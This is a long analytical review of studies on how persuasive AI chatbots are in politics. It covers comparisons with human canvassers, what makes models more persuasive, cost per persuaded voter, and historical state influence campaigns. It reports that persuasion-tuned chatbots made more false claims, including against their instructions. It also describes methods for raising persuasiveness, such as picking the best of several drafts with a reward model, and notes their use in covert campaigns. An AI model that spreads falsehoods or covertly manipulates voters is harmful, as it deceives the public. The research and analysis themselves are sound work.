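The canvassers in the third experiment came from a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, but AI's lead over them was about as large as its lead over the uncoached debaters. Canvassers usually work face to face, so having to type may have kept them from using much of their skill.

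The fourth experiment used real money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

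This is better evidence than a survey answer, but the sum was tiny and the participants had only just received it. We can infer little from it about whether a legislator would risk losing a seat, or a voter would risk losing a job, because of something an AI system wrote.

### Speed and length

AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to arrive, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by having some AI systems write at the debaters' pace and length.

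The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day to bring the overall average back toward the goal. For example, if the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 42. The slowed models ultimately averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds between messages. They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models at full speed, and their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

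The likely reason is that longer messages contain more claims. At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed. Participants rated the slowed models' arguments as weaker and said they learned less from them. Their ratings of how well the models understood them also fell, but only by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

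The evidence that speed and length affect persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers randomly assigned people to fast or slow models, so the slowing must have caused the drop in persuasion. But the slowing changed the delay, the length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even if the number of claims explains the drop, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular reader finds convincing. In the second case, a campaign that already knew which argument worked on its audience could persuade them with a short message.

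### Speech, short posts and private meetings

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times the debaters' pace in the chat window, and listeners can't follow much faster speech. An AI system on the telephone would therefore lose most of its speed advantage. It might still have more facts ready than a human. But coached debaters matched AI in text once both worked at the same pace, so a reasonable guess is that a talking AI would be about as persuasive as a very good human speaker.

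That guess could be wrong in either direction, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. A human's voice and physical presence may help build trust. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing. In the research they cite, attentive, non-judgemental listening also did not make video conversations more persuasive.

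AI gains little from its speed in a short post, which has room for only one or two claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with one-way messages of 200 words. According to the version published in *Science*, a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 and 3.6 points more, so a single message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Most posts are much shorter than 200 words, and their readers, unlike study participants, are not paid to finish them.

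*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message among American participants. The experiments in *Levers* were very large and found with two separate models that conversation was more persuasive, so they probably deserve more weight, but the benefit of conversation may depend on the issue and the audience.

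A private meeting between officials resembles these experiments least. The persuaders and their listeners were strangers, whereas an ambassador may have known a minister for years and can offer something in return for agreement. An AI system could still help the ambassador prepare. Coaching cut AI's lead over the debaters by about a third, which suggests that preparation would help but not fully make up for AI's speed. A negotiator who received suggestions from an AI system during the meeting, however, would have both the system's speed and their own standing. The ban on pasting kept the human persuaders from trying anything similar.

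### What makes a model more persuasive

*Levers* is also the best source on why some models persuade better than others. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 stances. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models had about the person.

Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which were thought to be considerably larger.

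Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this had no reliable effect. Using a reward model worked better. They trained this separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

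Choosing among a model's draft replies added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-weight models. A small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. The same method added only 0.6 points to models that companies had already post-trained heavily, perhaps because those models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. A government could therefore build a fairly persuasive system without owning one of the largest models, but it would gain less by applying this method to a model that was already among the best.

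The instructions given to models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal experiences).

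Giving the models in *Levers* personal information about participants added only 0.4 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found no reliable benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to individuals in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The models in *Levers* received at most a person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that someone has used every day for two years would have much more information about them, so these results don't rule out a larger benefit from long use. People also reveal their objections during a conversation, so a model can respond to those objections without a profile.

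### Why persuasive models made more false claims

Instructing models to use facts often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using another AI system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Overall, that version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August version, which was less persuasive.

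False claims don't seem to be inherently more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, an author of *Levers*, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that tries to produce dozens of facts may make false claims simply because it runs out of good facts. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this is fairly weak evidence because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points. The training on persuasive conversations is better evidence, because it made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

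AI systems therefore don't have to become less accurate to become more persuasive, but listeners do little to discourage false claims. In the later experiments against human experts, people were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. A developer or government that cared about accuracy would have to insist on it, because its audience mostly wouldn't notice false claims.

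A government also has reasons to care about accuracy. If an embassy publishes false statistics under its own name, journalists and the host government are likely to check them, and the embassy may lose more trust than the argument gained. A covert campaign has less to lose because it can abandon a discredited account, so it can use the most persuasive model available with less concern for accuracy.

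It is not clear that AI's growing persuasiveness has changed what the public believes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters and two randomised trials on the use of AI to look up political information. The institute concluded that greater persuasive ability had not yet led to more belief in misinformation. But people looking up information are not usually talking to a model instructed to persuade them, so this finding offers little reassurance about deliberate campaigns.

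### Candidates and campaign advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' preferences between candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The researchers then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbots were told to be respectful and to rely on facts.

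Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters moved towards Trump by less. The shifts were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, averaging about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

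These are shifts on a scale of preference, so few people may have changed sides. They are still striking because they occurred even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots also made inaccurate claims despite their instructions, and did so more for some candidates than for others. A government's own system might therefore spread falsehoods even if it were told to stick to the truth.

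The comparison with advertisements is less reliable, because the advertisements were tested in earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with an advertisement more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some Americans to watch a real campaign video in favour of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, and others to discuss the policy with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

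The researchers also planned to test a video arguing against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used an estimate from their earlier research, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The video's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

These videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. Part of AI's advantage must come from holding people's attention for longer. Showing people several advertisements might work as well as a conversation that takes the same amount of their time, but the experiment didn't test this.

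Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025, which brought the total to seven models and 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive on average in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised or lowered support for a policy by about 19 points, depending on which side it argued, compared with about 12 for Grok 4. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 were in between.

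These experiments also complicate the idea that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying facts. The researchers gave some models the instruction that had worked best in *Levers*, which was to use information. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with this instruction in August. Without the instruction, GPT-5 was much more likely to suggest something the person could do, such as calling a state representative. Conversations with more of these suggestions had larger shifts, but the suggestions may not be the cause, since a model may make them mainly to people who already seem to agree. Still, a system can evidently be very persuasive without making a special effort to supply facts.

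### Whether persuasiveness is approaching a ceiling

In earlier experiments, Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 no more persuasive than human campaign material. In August 2025, all four newer chatbots were more persuasive than the campaign video on college fees, with Claude Sonnet 4 ahead by about 9 points. This is good evidence that models became more persuasive, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the participants were different.

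Progress within 2025 is harder to see. Both of the later experiments tested Grok 4, so other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 beat it by about 3 points in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 6 in November. The newer Claude may be more persuasive, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The November experiment also had every chatbot argue against the participant's existing view, which the August one did not.

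AISI reports that persuasiveness rises with the computing power used in pre-training. This doesn't independently confirm the findings in *Levers*, because AISI is reporting data from the same experiments, in which its researchers took part. The rise was steady across models that differed more than ten-thousandfold in scale, but each gain of about 1.6 points required ten times as much computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points. The uncertainty ranged from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9, so the trend for the best models could be flat or continuing as before.

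Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions available in May 2025 would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The newer models tested against human experts averaged 13.9 points. Those experiments used fewer issues, so the lower average isn't evidence that progress had stopped, but there is no sign of a sudden jump either. The newest models tested were from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

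The results on speed suggest that people's reading speed may limit how persuasive AI systems can become, even if the systems write faster. Roughly tripling the claims per conversation, from 12 to 37, came with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern held, another gain of that size would take roughly another tripling, to more than 110 claims. At the models' usual length per claim, that would be over 5,000 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read.

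That calculation applies only to persuading people with more information. A future system might choose its arguments better or build trust over months, and nobody has measured how much more persuasive that could make it. *Levers* mentions theories that human psychology sets hard limits on persuasion, but its experiments don't show where those limits might lie. The measurement scale also limits the measured effect, since someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can't move up by more than 20 points.

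### Paid participants and one-sided conversations

Participants in the experiments comparing AI with human experts had chosen to take online surveys and earned about £12 an hour. The researchers excluded people who didn't engage properly. AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, including different types of participants, but the sample left out everyone who would never agree to such a conversation.

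In *Levers*, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, yet they continued for an average of seven. This suggests that many people find discussing politics with a chatbot fairly interesting once they have started. It doesn't show how many would start without being paid.

Each participant also heard from only one persuader, and nobody pointed out misleading claims or argued the other side. A government trying to turn a foreign public against a trade agreement would usually face opponents with their own AI systems. If both sides could produce 37 claims in a conversation, the advantage might disappear, or it might go to whichever side people heard from first. None of these four studies had two AI systems compete to persuade the same person.

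Nearly all of the evidence comes from Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, all fairly rich, allied democracies. Models may be less persuasive in languages they handle less well, or more persuasive in countries where people have fewer other sources to check their claims against. A government hoping to win over voters in Indonesia or Nigeria would have to guess from results in countries where both the languages and the access to other sources are different.

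## From a persuasive conversation to a changed election

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in survey answers. To change an election, a campaign also has to get enough voters to talk to the AI. The effect then has to last until polling day, despite whatever the other side tells those voters, and change how some of them vote.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to follow most of this chain, using two experiments with 10,417 people and a simulation of what persuasion would cost a real campaign.

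### How much of the effect lasts

In the first experiment, some participants discussed college fees for undocumented immigrants with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then answered three questions about immigration policy on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index. The chatbot raised the index by 0.363 points and the teacher's video by 0.349, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbots that claimed to be human were no more persuasive than those that didn't.

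Five weeks later, 3,412 participants answered the questions again. The chatbot's effect had fallen to 0.206 points and the video's to 0.196. Both were a little under three fifths of their initial size, so the chatbot's effect was no more durable than the video's. The gain in support for the lower college fees alone faded faster, from 13 points to about 5.

The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also added two topics, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public restrooms. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

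Those experiments concerned policies. The best evidence on candidates comes from Lin and colleagues, who questioned their American participants again more than a month after the conversations. They estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, as did 50 percent of the change in stated votes for Kamala Harris and 63 percent of the change in stated votes for Donald Trump.

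These estimates compare each person's initial change with their later one, so they also include changes that the chatbot didn't cause. A stricter test compares the randomly assigned groups directly. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still about 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one. But the groups no longer differed in practically any way in their intention to vote for Trump, and the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. This test can easily miss a small effect, so it remains very uncertain whether changes in voting intentions last.

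### The price of a persuaded voter

Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, unlike viewers at home. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers chose the lowest, 1 percent, because real campaigns often have little effect and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

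The calculation for advertisements starts with the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. One percent of that is 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 people who see the advertisement. Practitioners estimated that a thousand views cost about $50 during the 2024 election, so 2,000 views would cost about $100.

For chatbots, the researchers assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive outside the experiment. A campaign would then need 20 conversations to persuade one voter. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to, and the cost of a conversation includes about 5 cents for running the model:

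| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper in this comparison mainly because the two calculations treat the experimental effects differently. If advertisements kept 14 percent of their effect, as the median expert thought, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14 percent, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. The right discount for chatbots may be smaller, since people who choose to chat are presumably paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those from Prolific, so assuming no discount is generous to chatbots. They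 call the simulation a bounding exercise, and it doesn't establish that chatbots were cheaper.

They also concluded that traditional methods were easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes even at the pessimistic 1 percent. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain 5,500 votes.

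Meta's audience is much larger, and the estimate of one vote per 2,300 people is close to the one per 2,000 for video. But the Meta estimate assumes the full experimental effect, and that many millions of adults would respond as readily as the few thousand who saw a university's advertisement. A video advertisement doesn't need a response, so a campaign can reach more people by buying more views.

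Later models have changed one input to the cost estimate, the persuasive effect. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, chatbots' immediate effect on the question of college fees was about one and a half times that of a campaign video. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. The experiment had no follow-up survey, so it doesn't show how much of the effect lasts. Cheaper models would save almost nothing, because nearly all the money is spent on finding people who will talk.

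### Whether people choose to talk

American campaigns are now trying to start these conversations by text message. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted voters its operators had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the company Convos messaged more than a million voters for this campaign and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

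Both companies got about one conversation for every hundred voters or messages, much like the advertisements on Meta. These figures come from the firms selling the service and do not measure how many people changed their vote. Taylor won by a large margin. If each of the 10,000 conversations had raised the voter's chance of supporting her by three percentage points, she would have gained about 300 votes, but only a randomised trial could measure the actual effect.

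Experiments with neutral chatbots suggest that people can learn a lot from them without changing their vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that one such chatbot, BallotBot, had no clear effect on reported turnout or vote choice. Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments in which Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 young Americans with no party loyalty to ask a neutral chatbot about the parties' positions. Participants became about 13 percentage points better at identifying those positions on the issues they cared about, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. A chatbot that argues for one side might have a larger effect on votes.

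Voters, as well as campaigns, can start the conversation. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.3 million conversations between people and chatbots. Most of these users wanted information or help with a text, and few expressed an opinion. Zu's definition of politics includes tasks such as drafting a complaint to a government agency, so the share of conversations about elections must be smaller. The users had agreed to make their conversations available or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical.

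A campaign that relied on AI to contact voters might find each new round of voters harder to reach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 3,600 people in the United States and Britain a description of a campaign's approach, varying whether they would be talking to a human or an AI system. On average, people were lukewarm about taking part in either case. But they found the AI's approach less acceptable, thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Nobody in the experiment received a call or message, so people's actual behaviour might differ.

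California and North Dakota also require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking with a virtual assistant. This disclosure alone may not make the assistant less persuasive, judging by the experiment in which some chatbots claimed to be human. Disclosing the purpose matters more, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they learned beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them. A covert foreign operation would ignore such rules, but it would then have to hide both its purpose and its sponsor.

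### Points on a scale and votes

A shift in attitude is likely to change a vote only if it moves someone past the middle of the scale, so the number of changed votes depends on how many people start near the middle. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, although the average shift was only about 14 points.

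Lin and colleagues asked participants both how strongly they preferred each candidate and whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table shows the differences between people who talked with opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland it covers the standard version of the chatbot, which could use facts:

| Election | Difference in preference (points on a 100-point scale) | Difference in stated votes (percentage points) |
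|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The two measures happened to be fairly close in these elections. But the table compares two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so it overstates what one side's chatbot would achieve alone. Compared with their own answers beforehand, Americans became only 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one.

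Some of the gain came from people who already agreed with the chatbot. Supporters of each American candidate became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote after talking with their own side's chatbot. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed home adds one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches from the rival adds two.

All these are stated intentions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research to real behaviour such as signing petitions. But people can sign a petition immediately, while a vote may be weeks away, and the conversation's influence competes with everything else they hear before then.

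### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, a conversation makes people 3 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate, and 57 percent of that effect lasts until polling day. The 3-point effect is close to the American results above, and 57 percent is the share of the effect on immigration attitudes that Chen and colleagues found remained after five weeks.

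If the campaign talks with 2 percent of voters, its 200,000 conversations change 6,000 votes at first. By polling day, 3,420 of those changes remain, or 0.034 percent of the total vote. If it talks with half of all voters, 85,500 remain, or 0.86 percent. The margin between the candidates then moves by about 1.7 points if all of those voters would otherwise have backed the rival, and by about half as much if they would otherwise not have voted.

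Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Votes changed at 2% reach | Votes changed at 50% reach |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,420 | 85,500 |
| The shift is 9 points, about the size of the Canadian one | 10,260 | 256,500 |
| Only 38% of the effect lasts, as with support for lower college fees | 2,280 | 57,000 |
| Only 14% of the experimental effect survives outside the experiment | about 480 | about 12,000 |
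| The rival has an equally good chatbot and half the reach | 1,710 | 42,750 |

Reach makes the largest difference and is the hardest to achieve. Reaching 2 percent of the 10 million voters would take 200,000 conversations. At $2.39 to $3.68 each, they would cost well under a million dollars, a trivial sum for a state. But if one person in a hundred responds, which is the usual rate, texting every voter produces only 100,000 conversations. Reaching even 2 percent would therefore require twice the usual response, and no campaign could get near 50 percent by inviting people to chat.

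A widely used assistant might come closer. If 15 percent of voters asked the same assistant about the election and it argued for one candidate, it would change about 25,700 votes and could move the margin by half a point. In practice, several companies would share those users. The 3-point shift also comes from chatbots that argued openly, and an assistant that did so would probably lose some of its users.

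The last row of the table subtracts the effect of one side's messages from the other's, which may be wrong. A voter who hears both sides might remember only the second message, or stop listening to either side. The 57 percent figure is also based on a conversation about five weeks before the vote. A campaign could avoid most of the fading by waiting until the last few days, but Kalla and Broockman found that contact close to a general election had almost no effect.

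### From votes to foreign policy

Helping a candidate win does not by itself gain a foreign government anything abroad. Most people vote mainly on domestic matters, and rival parties often agree about alliances and trade. A new government also inherits treaties, debts and a budget. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the bailout terms their country's creditors had offered. About a week later, their government agreed to terms at least as harsh because the banks were running out of money. If a vote that decisive could not change the policy, a shift of one or two points could not have changed it either.

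A small shift matters most when the vote decides the policy, as it can in a referendum. In 1992, 50.7 percent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The other members then granted Denmark several exemptions, including one from defence cooperation that lasted until 2022. Less than 1 percent of voters would have had to switch sides for Denmark to accept the treaty without these exemptions.

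Moldova's October 2024 referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into the constitution was even closer. The proposal passed by about 10,500 votes out of nearly 1.5 million, so about 5,300 people switching sides would have defeated it. On the assumptions in the worked example, a chatbot campaign would have needed conversations with about a fifth of the voters to do that. With a 9-point shift, it would have needed about 7 percent. Even in a vote this close, 7 percent is several times the response rate that campaigns get from text messages.

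When parties must form coalitions, a few votes can also have a large effect, though not always the intended one. In Germany's election of February 2025, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a party that opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament. If it had entered, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would have lacked a majority between them and would probably have needed the Greens, who strongly supported arming Ukraine. A foreign government that helped Wagenknecht's party win those votes in order to weaken German support for Ukraine might therefore have brought the Greens into government.

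A change of government can end a country's part in a war. Spain's Socialists had promised to bring troops home from Iraq and began the withdrawal soon after winning the March 2004 election. But they won by about 5 points, roughly three times the change in margin in the worked example if half of all voters have the persuasive conversation.

Public support for a war or an alliance also matters between elections, when a parliament votes on money or troops. A foreign campaign might then need to change only enough opinion to worry a few wavering legislators, but it would have to maintain that change for as long as parliament kept voting on the issue. If the effect of a conversation kept falling at the rate Chen and colleagues measured over five weeks, less than a third would remain after ten weeks, and the campaign would have to persuade many of the same people again.

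## What state influence campaigns have achieved, with and without AI

States were trying to change each other's elections long before AI, and researchers have measured some of the results. Open aid, open threats and Russian television in Ukraine all seem to have changed votes, but a large covert campaign on Twitter apparently did not. AI mainly lowers the cost of covert online campaigns, which have the weakest record of changing votes.

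### Aid, threats and dirty tricks

*When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), by the political scientist Dov Levin, examines cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side win another country's election. They did this in one of every nine competitive elections for national leadership between 1946 and 2000. In some cases they paid for campaigns or released damaging information about the side they opposed. In others they offered the country more aid before election day, or withdrew existing aid.

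Levin compared these elections with others, adjusting for factors such as economic growth. On average, the assisted side gained about 3 percentage points of the vote, and open interventions worked better than secret ones. In the worked example above, a chatbot campaign that talked with half of all voters gained less than one point.

The main weakness of Levin's estimate is that great powers choose where to intervene. The estimate is too high if they tend to back candidates who are already gaining support, and too low if they tend to help candidates in trouble. The data also exclude interventions that nobody discovered.

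*Russia Has Been Meddling in Foreign Elections for Decades* (Way and Casey, 2018) examined 27 Russian attempts since 1991 and found that they had made little difference. Among the attempts before 2014, all in former Soviet countries, only the one in Ukraine in 1994 seemed to have mattered. This may be compatible with Levin's finding of an average gain of three points. Most of Levin's cases are American and from the Cold War, and a three-point gain would rarely change the winner, so it is easy to miss when judging elections one at a time.

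AI adds little to the methods that worked best in Levin's data, such as promises of aid. A language model can draft the promise, but voters believe it because the government making it can pay.

### Russian television in Ukraine

The best evidence that foreign media can change votes comes from Ukrainian villages near the Russian border. Russian television signals reached some places, but hills and other features blocked them in others nearby. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) used this variation to study Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. They compared precincts that could receive the signal with neighbouring ones that couldn't, and also surveyed individual voters.

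Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the part of Ukraine that Peisakhin and Rozenas studied (*AJPS Author Summary*, 2018). The evidence suggested that it did this by changing people's minds, rather than by getting more of Russia's existing supporters to vote. But it mostly persuaded people who had supported pro-Russian candidates before, while opponents of Russia either didn't respond or moved further away. Russia gained overall because the area had long leaned towards it, and the same broadcasts might have lost it votes in western Ukraine.

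Reception depends on terrain, which may be related to other things that affect votes, such as how often villagers cross the border. Comparing neighbours reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The elections also took place just after Russia annexed Crimea, when Ukrainians were following the news unusually closely. Russia's preferred candidates still lost both elections nationally.

Like the Fox News viewers discussed earlier, these viewers had chosen their channel and could watch it every evening. The study therefore gives some support to the view that influence comes from controlling the sources people use every day, at least when the audience is already sympathetic.

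### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's campaign got much less of its audience's attention. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account details with a polling firm. The firm surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts that could have appeared in these people's feeds and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as foreign operations.

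An estimated 32 million Americans may have had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency in their feeds, but a tenth of users accounted for 98 percent of the exposure. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the influence campaign mostly reached people already likely to vote for Trump.

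Exposure to the posts had no detectable relationship with changes in people's opinions or votes. The best estimate was that it lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. This estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If the posts affected nobody else, a gain of 0.78 points among users would be less than 0.2 points across the whole electorate, which is smaller than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

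Nobody randomly assigned the Russian posts, so the people who received many of them differed from those who received few. Eady and his co-authors compared each person's later answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes differences that stay constant but not those that change during a campaign. They also couldn't tell which posts people had actually read. Because few undecided voters received many of the posts, the study provides little evidence of how such voters would have reacted. It also leaves out Facebook and Russia's theft and release of Democratic emails, which dominated American news for days at a time.

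### Romania, Moldova and Hungary

Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO who had been in single digits in most polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, with 23 percent of the vote. President Klaus Iohannis then declassified intelligence files describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the runoff.

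It was less clear who ran the campaign. The intelligence services thought it looked like the work of a state and compared it with Russian operations elsewhere, but the files contained little direct proof. Prosecutors later blamed firms linked to Russia. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Generative AI seems to have played a small part compared with the paid influencers and coordinated accounts.

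Videos promoting Georgescu drew tens of millions of views in a country of 19 million people, but nobody has established how many votes they changed. Romanian authorities barred him from the rerun in May 2025. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41 percent in the first round, more than the two men's combined share in November 2024. This suggests that far-right candidates had plenty of support without the suspicious accounts, though anger at the annulment may have added to it. Simion lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, who favours the European Union.

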